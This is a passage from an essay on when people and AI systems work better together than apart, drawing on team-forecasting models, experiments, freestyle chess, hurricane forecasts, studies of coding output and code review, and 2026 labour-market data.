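The planner and the program together forecast better than either does alone only when the program has between 20 and about 60 clues. Below 20, the planner does better alone. A program with 10 clues, for example, mostly repeats what the planner knows, and the false confirmation does more harm than its four new clues do good. With 50, the benefit of the new clues outweighs the confusion. Above about 60, the program does better alone. With 75, the planner still forecasts better with the program than without it, but the company would do better to use the program's forecast unchanged.

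The last column shows that the upper threshold comes entirely from the planner's mistake. A planner who weighed the evidence correctly would always improve the result, since even the 75-clue program lacks a few of the planner's clues. But with that program the improvement is only 0.3 points on the 100-point scale, which may not justify paying a planner's salary.

The size of the overlap matters as much as the quality of the program. If the planner has at most half of the program's clues, even a weak program helps. In this example, no team gain is possible when the overlap is above three-quarters. If the planner has only a tenth of the program's clues, the upper threshold rises from about 60 clues to about 287, and with no overlap there is no upper threshold.

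Amin and colleagues also show that the overlap stays roughly constant while an AI gathers more clues from the same pool of sources. So a steadily improving AI will eventually pass the upper threshold, unless people get better at using it. This conclusion depends on the particular mistake people make in the model. Real people make other mistakes, such as ignoring good advice.

### What experiments have found

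Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare the results, they divided each difference in average performance by the spread of individual scores. On this scale, teams did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

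The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The average team gain was 0.46 when people outperformed the AI and -0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This broadly fits the Bayesian model, although in the model a team can still outperform a machine that is somewhat better than the person.

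Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, which gave 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams did 0.53 better than people alone. Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested AI alone, and in these the teams did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so individual numbers may be wrong, but the pattern matches the earlier review, and the two reviews share almost no studies.

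The update also found larger team gains where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because a person who does a separate part of the work has no reason to second-guess the machine's part. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work in advance.

#### Who wins the disagreements

Averages don't show where a team goes wrong. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) look at the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. If the team always keeps an answer on which both agree, it beats the AI exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI. It beats the person exactly when the AI is right in more than half of the cases where the person defers to the AI.

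Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. They found a team gain in three. The table compares one of those three, on videos of the bowel, with a study of knee scans in which the team fell short.

| | Knee scans | Bowel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
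| Together | 77% | 80% |
| Clinician overruled the AI: right / wrong | 202 / 238 | 954 / 251 |
| Clinician gave way to the AI: right / wrong | 46 / 21 | 827 / 540 |

In all four studies without a team gain, the AI outperformed the people. Campagner and colleagues describe this as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in the knee study, the radiologists rejected a correct answer from the AI 238 times and dropped a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. This suggests that they lost more accuracy by resisting the AI than by deferring to it. The AI in this study was simulated, so the radiologists may have had little chance to learn when it was reliable.

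In an experiment on checking AI systems for safety, people's deference to the machine hurt the team's results. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 paid online raters judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, the most common answer among three raters was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time. Because the raters and Claude made different mistakes, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent, almost 13 points more than Claude alone.

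Almost none of the possible improvement materialised. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, model and confidence measure for choosing between the person's answer and the machine's, and even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Showing raters three candidate answers from Sonnet didn't help either. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent, so seeing its answers removed many of the corrections that made people useful. Shi and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks on which models did poorly, so other tasks would usually leave less room for improvement.

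#### Doctors and feedback

Trials with doctors show some progress in how people use AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports a trial with 70 clinicians and a system designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 when it gave it second, compared with 75 per cent with ordinary resources. The collaborative design helped the doctors, but the AI alone scored 90 per cent. Although the difference between the AI and the teams was not statistically significant,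 the trial gives no sign that the teams did better than the AI alone.

Laboratory experiments may underestimate what experienced teams can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 gave participants in any condition feedback on whether their answers were right. A typical participant did 30 trials in one session without feedback. The average team gain was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied feedback experimentally. The evidence that feedback helps is therefore weak, but the criticism of the experiments is fair, since people can hardly learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. Supply-chain planners face a similar difficulty because their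 feedback is late and hard to interpret.

### The rise and end of freestyle chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that were already stronger than they were. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. Later online events, called freestyle chess, allowed any combination of people and chess programs (engines). Players called these teams centaurs. The forum history by Ozymandias (2019) lists eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008 with $132,000 in prizes. Amateurs who were skilled at using engines won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters.

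Engines could enter by themselves, so these events also tested the machine alone. Nickel reported that the engine Rybka took third place in the second tournament without human help. The organisers planned to slow down the next event "to allow human participants to play a more constructive role", so even then people evidently needed time to add anything.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares about 850 tournament performances by freestyle players, who team up with engines, with a similar number by engines alone, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the 2013 engine's choice of move, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than those of engines playing alone. Many of the engine-only games allowed more thinking time, which may explain part of this difference. Working as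 a team probably did improve play, but by less than popular accounts of human-computer "centaurs" suggest.

It is hard to say exactly when teams of a person and an engine, known as centaurs, stopped beating engines alone. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen found it difficult to see much advantage in adding a person. In a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine finished first and the best centaur third. People had contributed mainly by choosing between engines that disagreed and by recognising positions that engines misjudged, such as fortresses, where a player who is behind can hold out indefinitely. Developers improved the engines until such misjudgements were rare. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program had taken over the choice between engines too.

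People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In American Chess Magazine (2023), the world correspondence champion Jon Edwards described what a person could still contribute. With White, Edwards looked for openings that led to fixed pawn structures and long manoeuvring, even if the engine rated the position as exactly equal. Edwards also advised players to give up favourite openings that engines rated as inferior, in effect advising them to overrule the engine less. A commenter in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games in the next world championship, which began in 2022. If engines can defend almost any position, even a brilliant human idea will rarely win a game.

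In the 2018 post *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin passed on the claim that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years. Chess roughly fits this claim, since adding a person to an engine helped from the late 1990s until some time after 2008, and perhaps longer in correspondence games. One commenter replied that a game in which both sides see everything is a poor guide to other work. That is a good objection, because a chess player has no information about the position that the engine lacks. Human help therefore only corrected flaws in the engine, which developers could remove.

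### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

Weather forecasting is a more practical case, although people and machines work from much of the same data there too. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the centre ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. Forecasters consult this model and others before they decide on the official forecast, so it is the joint work of people and machines.

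Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, which people and machines produce together, in the 2026 season through 6 September. Its advantage was up to 30 per cent for predictions five days ahead. The model predicted storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

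The 30 per cent figure could shrink, because it comes from only part of a season, which contains few storms. Forecasters may also have aims besides accuracy. If a predicted path swings back and forth every few hours, people deciding whether to evacuate may stop listening, so a steadier forecast could be more useful even if slightly less accurate. But for someone who only wants the best estimate of a storm's path, using the model unchanged has the better record so far. A possible explanation, based on the Bayesian model, is that forecasters treat agreement among weather models as independent confirmation, although the models share many of the same observations, and so give the weaker ones too much weight.

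### Can a team gain last?

In chess, and apparently in predicting storm paths, people had little information that the machine lacked. A buyer who hears by phone that a supplier's furnace is failing does have such information, and the example with a small overlap suggests that the gain from it could persist even if the program improved greatly.

It could still end if the program gained access to the phone call, or if the buyer told the program about the furnace and let it place the order. The trial of planners' overrides would show whether the company still needs the buyer's decision or only the buyer's information. To measure the team gain as well, the company would have to add a group of products that buyers order without the program.

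Researchers should also record how often the person is right when the machine is wrong. If the team only chooses between their two answers, its gain over the machine can't exceed the share of such cases. With a machine that is right 97 per cent of the time, a person could add at most 3 percentage points, and only by catching every mistake without introducing any. Those 3 points might still justify several salaries if the mistakes included ordering ten times too much stock, so the company should weigh each error by its cost.

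Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a positive result does not account for the time and effort needed to achieve it. It can also hide groups of cases in which the team does worse, and nobody knows how long it will hold once developers update the AI or people change how they use it. A company could check whether the gain lasts by repeating the test with each new model, using the same staff and fresh cases. If the gain shrank each time, as it did in chess, the team's advantage would be temporary. If it held steady while the program alone kept improving, people would probably be contributing something the program could not get elsewhere.

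Mathematics looks more like chess than like buying gears, because models can learn from what experts publish and mathematicians can use Lean to settle disagreements about a proof. The most likely lasting gain from adding a person is in ideas that nobody has written down, such as Alpöge's plan for the Riemann hypothesis. But a mathematician can give such an idea to a machine in an afternoon, while a buyer has to make a new phone call every week.

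## Whether the remaining human steps protect jobs and pay

A buyer who has to make a new phone call every week still has a job, but the need for those calls doesn't by itself determine the pay. The hopeful argument is that pay should rise. If software makes forecasts almost free, the company can afford many more orders, but each one still needs a call to the supplier. The people who make the calls are then in short supply, like the person who settled disputes while the computer could only prove lemmas, and they can ask for more money.

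The size of the gain depends on how well machine work can stand in for human work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI and human effort in software development. If machine work *M* and human work *H* count equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output *Y* of

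1/*Y*³ = ½ (1/*M*³ + 1/*H*³)

The table keeps human work at 1 and pays each input what it adds to output.

| Machine work | Output | Value of an hour of human work | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 2.15 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 2.52 | 99.9% |

Doubling the machine work raises output by only 21 per cent, but it more than doubles the value of an hour of human work. Even unlimited machine work could not raise output by more than 26 per cent, because people would still do the same amount of their part. Nearly all the income would go to people, as long as machines could not learn to do that part.

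*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) shows how this dependence can eventually hurt workers. In its model, doing a task produces data that can train a machine to do it. If tasks depend strongly on one another, cheaper machine work increases the need for the tasks that people still do. Doing more of those tasks produces more data, so machines eventually learn them too. Wages rise at first and then level off. If companies can easily substitute one task for another, they may instead concentrate on the tasks that machines already do well. Some tasks then never produce enough data to be automated, and wages can keep growing.

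The buyer's calls fit this account if the company records them. The model also predicts that people will keep doing some tasks for a long time. If the stock of machines is fixed, each halving of the share of tasks that people do takes longer than the last, because people remain cheaper than computing for some tasks.

### Why AI may take a step that people do better

AI can also take over a human step that it still does poorly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models a job as a series of steps, and a company can organise each step in one of three ways. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the result, asking for another attempt until it is right. In an automated step, AI passes its result to the next AI step without anyone checking it. A chain is a series of consecutive AI steps with a single human check at the end.

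Let *t*ᴹ be the time a person needs to do a step, *t*ᴬ the time they need to prompt the AI and check one attempt, and *q* the chance that an attempt succeeds. On average the AI needs 1/*q* attempts, so the expected human time is:

- manual step: *t*ᴹ
- augmented step: *t*ᴬ / *q*
- chain: *t*ᴬ of the last step / (the *q*s of all its steps multiplied together)

A person has the advantage on a single step if *t*ᴹ is less than *t*ᴬ / *q*, but may still lose that step to the computer. For example, suppose a planner at the bicycle maker prepares an order in three steps. The job is invented, but the numbers come from the paper. Times are in minutes.

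| Step | Person does it | Person checks one attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and clean the shops' sales records | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Adjust for one-off events, such as a rival's closing-down sale | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft the order | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the company assigns each step separately, the planner should do the first two and AI should draft the order. But the company can also combine steps.

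| Arrangement | Calculation | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Planner does the first two steps, AI drafts the order | 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 | 35.4 |
| Planner collects the records, AI chains the other two steps | 25 + 4/(0.3 × 0.9) | 39.8 |
| AI chains the first two steps, then drafts the order separately | 3.5/(0.95 × 0.3) + 4/0.9 | 16.7 |
| AI chains all three steps | 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) | 15.6 |

The planner is almost twice as fast as the AI at adjusting for one-off events, but the arrangement that takes the least time gives that step to the AI. If the planner did it, the AI would have to stop after the first step, and someone would spend 25 minutes doing or checking the records. When the AI does all three steps in a row, it needs about four attempts, but each check takes only four minutes.

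Comparative advantage therefore protects a human step less well when machines can easily do the steps next to it. This result assumes that the planner can spot every failure by looking at the finished order. A planner who saw only the order might miss that the AI had ignored the rival's sale. If properly checking work that included the first two steps took more than about nine minutes, the planner would go back to doing those steps. The calculation also assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, but an AI that misunderstands the sale may misunderstand it every time.

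Theorem proving avoids the first problem because Lean can check the result of a long chain of steps. A model can therefore take hundreds of steps unsupervised, including some that a mathematician would do better.

### What chaining does to pay

In the long-run version of the model, a remaining human step protects pay only if the step is hard to learn, because a job's hourly wage is the total value of the skills its tasks require. Suppose the planner's three steps require skills worth 15, 20 and 15 dollars an hour, so someone who can do them all earns 50. If checking a finished order takes only the skill of drafting one, the company can hire a checker for 15 dollars an hour, and the labour cost of an order falls from about 29.50 dollars to 3.90. If checking requires an understanding of all three steps, the checker still earns 50 dollars an hour, and the labour cost falls only to 13 dollars.

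Companies also choose which tasks to combine into one job. A professor wipes the board, even though someone paid less could do it, because finding that person in the middle of a lecture would take longer than wiping it. AI can make a broad job cheaper to fill by removing the need for some skills, but it can also make it easier for specialists to hand work to each other. The model therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

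It does predict that change may come suddenly. In another of the paper's examples, a person can do a hard step in 6 minutes and an easy one in 8, and a single measure of AI quality determines the success rate on both. As quality rises from 0.5 to 0.92, the company uses AI only for the easy step, and total human time falls from 14 minutes to about 10.3. Just above 0.92, chaining the two steps becomes worthwhile, and by 0.99 human time falls to 4.5 minutes. Several years of modest effects would therefore be weak evidence that the next improvement's effect will be modest too.

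### Do companies chain steps?

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* tests these ideas with lists of tasks in US occupations and data on which tasks people were giving to Claude. The lists have no order, so the researchers asked a language model to put the tasks in order. They also used 525 business processes, including procurement and inventory, whose steps practitioners had recorded in sequence.

AI steps tended to be next to each other. The average run of AI steps was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random. In comparisons of similar tasks across occupations, AI was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task directly before or after. Whether AI did a task two places away made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for the kind of work.

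In the remaining test, the researchers examined whether scattering the steps that suit AI makes companies use it less. A company might have AI do two such steps in sequence if they are adjacent, but leave both to people if a step that is hard for AI separates them. The researchers found this pattern in the business processes but could not detect it in the occupations, perhaps because the language model's ordering of the steps was too rough.

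These results are consistent with chaining, but neighbouring tasks also resemble one another in ways the researchers may not have measured. None of the tests shows that people would have been better at a step that AI took over. Runs averaged fewer than two steps, so companies had barely begun to chain work when Anthropic collected the data.

### When partial automation is cheaper

Companies might also keep people because the last few per cent of accuracy cost too much. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a company that chooses how accurate to make its AI. Greater accuracy requires more data, larger models and longer training, and each addition helps less than the one before. The company may therefore stop at a system that handles most of a task and pay people to do the rest.

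In an invented example of the trade-off, a bicycle maker spends 100,000 dollars a year on people who inspect welds. It can buy software that handles 70 per cent of the inspection for 30,000 dollars a year, 95 per cent for 90,000 dollars, or all of it for 300,000 dollars. It can also share the cost of the software with other companies that inspect the same kind of welds and each spend as much on inspection.

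| Share of inspection automated | Saving for one company alone | Saving for each of 10 companies | Saving for each of 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40,000 | 67,000 | 69,700 |
| 95% | 5,000 | 86,000 | 94,100 |
| 100% | −200,000 | 70,000 | 97,000 |

A company on its own should automate 70 per cent. Ten companies should choose 95 per cent, and a hundred should automate everything.

Li and colleagues estimated real costs for 420 tasks that computer vision could help with. If each company paid for its own system, automation would be worthwhile for about 11 per cent of the pay for those tasks, and most of the saving would come from partial automation. If companies shared a system, automation would be worthwhile for a much larger share, and companies that adopted it would typically automate most of the task, leaving a small part to people.

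Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their own results on sharing weaken that conclusion for language models, because millions of customers already share the cost of developing the same model. The conclusion is more persuasive for unusual tasks, such as inspecting a part that only one factory makes. Even then, partial automation may not protect many jobs. If software handles 95 per cent of inspection, the company needs only a twentieth as many hours of human inspection for each bicycle.

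### More code, but fewer extra releases

Programming is the best place to test these mechanisms, because AI took over a large part of the work early and software companies keep detailed records. In what appears to be the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Demirer and colleagues measured coding activity in commits (saved changes to code). Commits rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and 180 per cent with autonomous ones. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the extra activity brought only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases.

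Quartz (2026) reports that conversational assistants increased lines of code by 741 per cent, code submitted for review by 65 per cent and finished releases by 20 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to human bottlenecks. They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar gap at 718 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, its developers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code but did not clearly complete more tasks, and Chen and Stratton can rule out a gain of more than 12 per cent in completed tasks. Reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. They found no significant change in employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent in engineers,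 so a moderate loss of engineering jobs remains possible.

He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that tried to get past the bottleneck (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026). In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to code) they each merged per month. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among users and non-users alike, so AI may or may not have caused it. The proposed changes also became larger, which suggests that developers did not meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

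The company's total pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Reviewers became scarce at first, as the hopeful argument predicts, but the company responded mostly by using AI to review code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

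The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring. But He and colleagues had no data on outages, security flaws or how hard the code will be to maintain, and some of these problems may take years to appear.

### A lasting bottleneck or a delay?

He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgement have become the bottleneck. Their results fit a temporary delay at least as well, because within a year the company had stopped requiring human attention for about a third of its changes. In the terms of the chaining model, it removed a human check and let the chain continue. Demirer also told MIT Sloan that AI tools can resolve some bottlenecks, as long as the processes aren't "defined by technical or institutional knowledge". That exception could still cover a lot of work. At He and colleagues' company, AI use raised output by 44 per cent in code collections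 created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones, where long-serving staff may hold much of the important knowledge in their heads.

The missing downloads suggest a different limit. If people have no time for more apps, faster review won't increase app use. This limit may well last, but it doesn't help programmers. Their work becomes more valuable only when it is in short supply, and a shortage of customers makes it less valuable, because a company that can't sell more software will use faster tools to employ fewer people.

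App store data may also miss some of what people gain. In the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan speculates that future software will often be tailored to one person or team. A spreadsheet tool that a buyer builds for personal use never appears in a store. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that its figures do not show how much usable software resulted.

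The studies of releases and review end in spring 2026 or earlier, before the strongest current agents came out. They are good evidence that human steps were limiting output then, but weak evidence that the same steps will still limit it in 2028. Researchers could test whether the bottleneck is lasting by recording the human hours spent on each release. If those hours stayed level through several generations of AI, people would probably be doing something that agents could not. If the hours kept falling without more failures, the bottleneck would have been temporary.

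### Jobs and pay in 2026

AI's effects on employment across the US economy were still small by mid-2026. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) scored each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do, at each stage from before chatbots to agents. They used the official Current Population Survey to compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. They report effects per standard deviation of the increase in exposure, which is roughly the gap between an average office job and an average computer job.

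For each such unit, total employment fell by about 1.9 per cent relative to occupations with similar workers, which is not clearly different from zero. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent. Most of that decline came from young people without a degree, while the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose by between 4 and 5 per cent. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had last worked in these occupations, which suggests that companies hired fewer of them rather than laying more off. It rose by about half a percentage point among graduates.

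Average hourly pay in the more exposed occupations rose by about 2 per cent because these occupations now employ older and more educated people. Dominski and colleagues found no change in pay for workers of the same age and education. There is no sign yet of the rise in pay expected from scarce human steps or the fall expected from cheap compute.

The decline in young workers may have causes other than AI. Adjusting for how much people in each occupation worked remotely reduced the estimated decline by up to half, and most of the evidence for a fall as large as 8 per cent comes from the first two quarters of 2026. The comparison years before generative AI show no such decline, so AI is a plausible cause of at least part of it.

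Counts of layoffs give a much smaller figure. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though laid-off designers can't easily become electricians.

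The count could be wrong in either direction. Narayanan says that in every case he and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. But the count misses companies that simply stop hiring junior staff, and Dominski and colleagues seem to have found reduced hiring. The latest national figures don't resolve this. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) reports 4.0 per cent unemployment and stalled hiring, which AI could explain only in part.

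### Radiologists, translators and software engineers

Narayanan cites three occupations as evidence that cheaper machine work does not destroy jobs. He says that radiologist employment has grown, although Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the occupation would almost disappear within five years. He also says that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable and that AI is not replacing software engineers.

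Official survey data so far support the claim about software engineers. Dominski and colleagues cite an analysis of the Current Population Survey in which software development grew through early 2025. In their own analysis, computer and mathematical occupations account for only 2 per cent of the estimated decline in young workers, although AI's abilities advanced most there. Office and administrative support accounts for 42 per cent, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Much customer service is a series of conversations, each with a clear end, so a company may need few human checks between steps. That would fit the chaining model, but Dominski and colleagues did not test it.

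Radiologists' employment will hold steady only if demand for their work grows as fast as AI saves them time. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. To stay fully occupied, the same radiologists would need 79 per cent more scans to read, or other work such as biopsies and talking to patients. Health systems with long waiting lists may well provide this extra work for some years.

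The number of translators is harder to interpret, because it can stay stable whether or not their pay falls. Someone who used to translate contracts and now corrects a machine's version at half the rate per word still counts as a translator. They earn the same per hour if correcting is twice as fast, but less if clients cut the rate further because many more people can do the correcting.

Narayanan's other example, bank tellers, shows that the remaining human steps can protect jobs for decades and then stop protecting them. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. The number of tellers in the United States has since fallen sharply as customers have moved to banking on their phones and no longer need branches.

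### Employment, wages and labour's share

Employment, wages and labour's share of income can move in different directions, and the three views of human work make different predictions about each.

| | People keep the work that needs judgement | Machines can do all essential work | People stay to set aims and understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Holds up, with more deciding and checking | May hold up in work not worth automating | Could be high or low |
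| Wages | Rise for people who do the scarce human steps | May rise at first, then cannot exceed the cost of the compute that would replace the worker | Depend on what owners, the law and the public will pay for |
| Labour's share | Holds up or rises | Falls towards zero as compute grows | Could fall a long way while people stay in charge |

Steady employment fits all three columns, so employment is a poor test, although people quote it most often. Wages are more informative if researchers track pay for particular human steps, such as reviewing code or approving orders. If pay for reviewing code rises as AI writes more of the code, that would favour the hopeful argument. If it instead falls with the price of an AI review, Restrepo's ceiling has begun to apply.

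Labour's share distinguishes best between the first two views, but it changes slowly and can change for unrelated reasons. A boom in chip makers' profits could lower it even if no company had automated any jobs. Researchers can get an earlier indication from companies' AI spending per worker. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from 42 to 856 dollars per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If a developer costs the company 15,000 dollars a month, AI's share of the combined spending on developers and Claude Code rose from about 0.3 to 5.4 per cent. With the low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated, AI's share should stop growing once human work becomes the scarce part. If AI's share keeps growing while the company produces the same software with fewer developers, the remaining human steps are not protecting labour's share.

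## Whether judgement can be delegated, or lost through disuse

People might keep the remaining human steps because those steps take judgement, even if doing them doesn't protect pay. That depends on whether machines can exercise that judgement, and on whether people still have it after years of leaving the underlying work to machines.

### Learning how someone values outcomes

A program can learn how a person values outcomes from the choices that person makes. The usual method gives each option a score and assumes that people mostly, but not always, pick the option with the higher score. If option A has score *a* and option B has score *b*, then

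probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp((*b* − *a*) / *k*))

Here exp is the exponential function and *k* measures how inconsistent the person is. The program adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices.

Suppose a manager at the bicycle maker often has to choose between paying for air freight and accepting a day's delay. The manager pays 73 per cent of the time when the freight costs 200 dollars, half the time when it costs 300, and 27 per cent of the time when it costs 400. These choices fit the formula if a day's delay is as bad as losing 300 dollars and *k* is 100. The program has learned from the choices how the manager values a day's delay, although nobody stated it.

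In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone having to define a good one. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one about 900 times, which took less than an hour. Similarly, the supermarket researchers used store managers' changes to learn how the company preferred to spread out the work of handling goods.

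But past choices reflect mistakes as well as values. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that the two cannot be told apart from behaviour alone, even by preferring the simplest explanation. The program needs a further assumption about how people make mistakes, or someone has to ask the manager.

People within a company also disagree about what outcomes are worth. If the sales director puts the cost of a day's delay at 500 dollars and the finance director puts it at 100, the average of 300 may suit neither. The program can report both figures, but the company has to decide which to use. And if the company starts supplying a discount chain that cancels late orders, the old figure will be wrong, and the company won't yet have made any choices from which the program could learn a new one. A program can therefore value outcomes in decisions that a company makes often, as long as someone notices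 when the company's circumstances or aims have changed.

### Cases the rules do not cover

The best-known test of unfamiliar tasks is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Memorising old puzzles helps little because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle. In December 2024 an OpenAI model scored 87.5 per cent on the original version, so it was already hard to argue that machines could only repeat what they had seen. Results on the First Proof problems, which mathematicians had kept offline, support the same conclusion.

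These tests all have answers that someone can check, but a supply-chain problem such as a closed port doesn't. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) contrasts AI's success on open problems in mathematics with its performance on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world, or have little data. A quarrel with a supplier over a faulty batch has all three features. But Tao is describing present systems, so the contrast may not last.

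Failures can also go unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers paired patients who developed sepsis with patients who did not, the model gave the higher risk score to the patient who developed it in only 63 per cent of pairs. Guessing would have achieved 50 per cent. Staff had not discovered the weakness in routine use. This model was far simpler than today's, but a better one could still handle a case badly without giving any warning.

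Sánchez reports that the obvious safeguard, having a person step in, is weaker than it sounds. Radiologists reading mammograms became much less accurate when an AI's suggestions were wrong, and bad advice from a language model misled even physicians who had been trained to use AI critically. A person with enough judgement to handle an unusual case alone can still fail to use it when a machine has already given an answer.

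### Choosing what is worth doing

The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau expects people's taste in problems to become their least replaceable ability, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Litt is more cautious and says only that AI systems are arguably worse than people at asking questions right now. Most direct tests come from AI research, where researchers can soon find out by experiment whether an idea works.

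*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model could pick the better of two research ideas before anyone ran the experiments. On 45 difficult pairs about language processing, a system trained on past results chose correctly 29 times. Human experts chose correctly 22 times, although each prediction combined the views of five people who together spent more than 45 minutes on it. With only 45 pairs, the size of the system's lead is very uncertain. But the experts did no better than guessing, so their judgement on these pairs gives little reason to keep such choices with people.

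*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models to make the same kind of choice. They would shortlist ideas when another model has generated hundreds and testing them all would cost too much. AI would then both propose and select the methods. In both studies, though, people had already set the goal and the benchmark, so the models could predict which method would score higher without deciding whether the score mattered.

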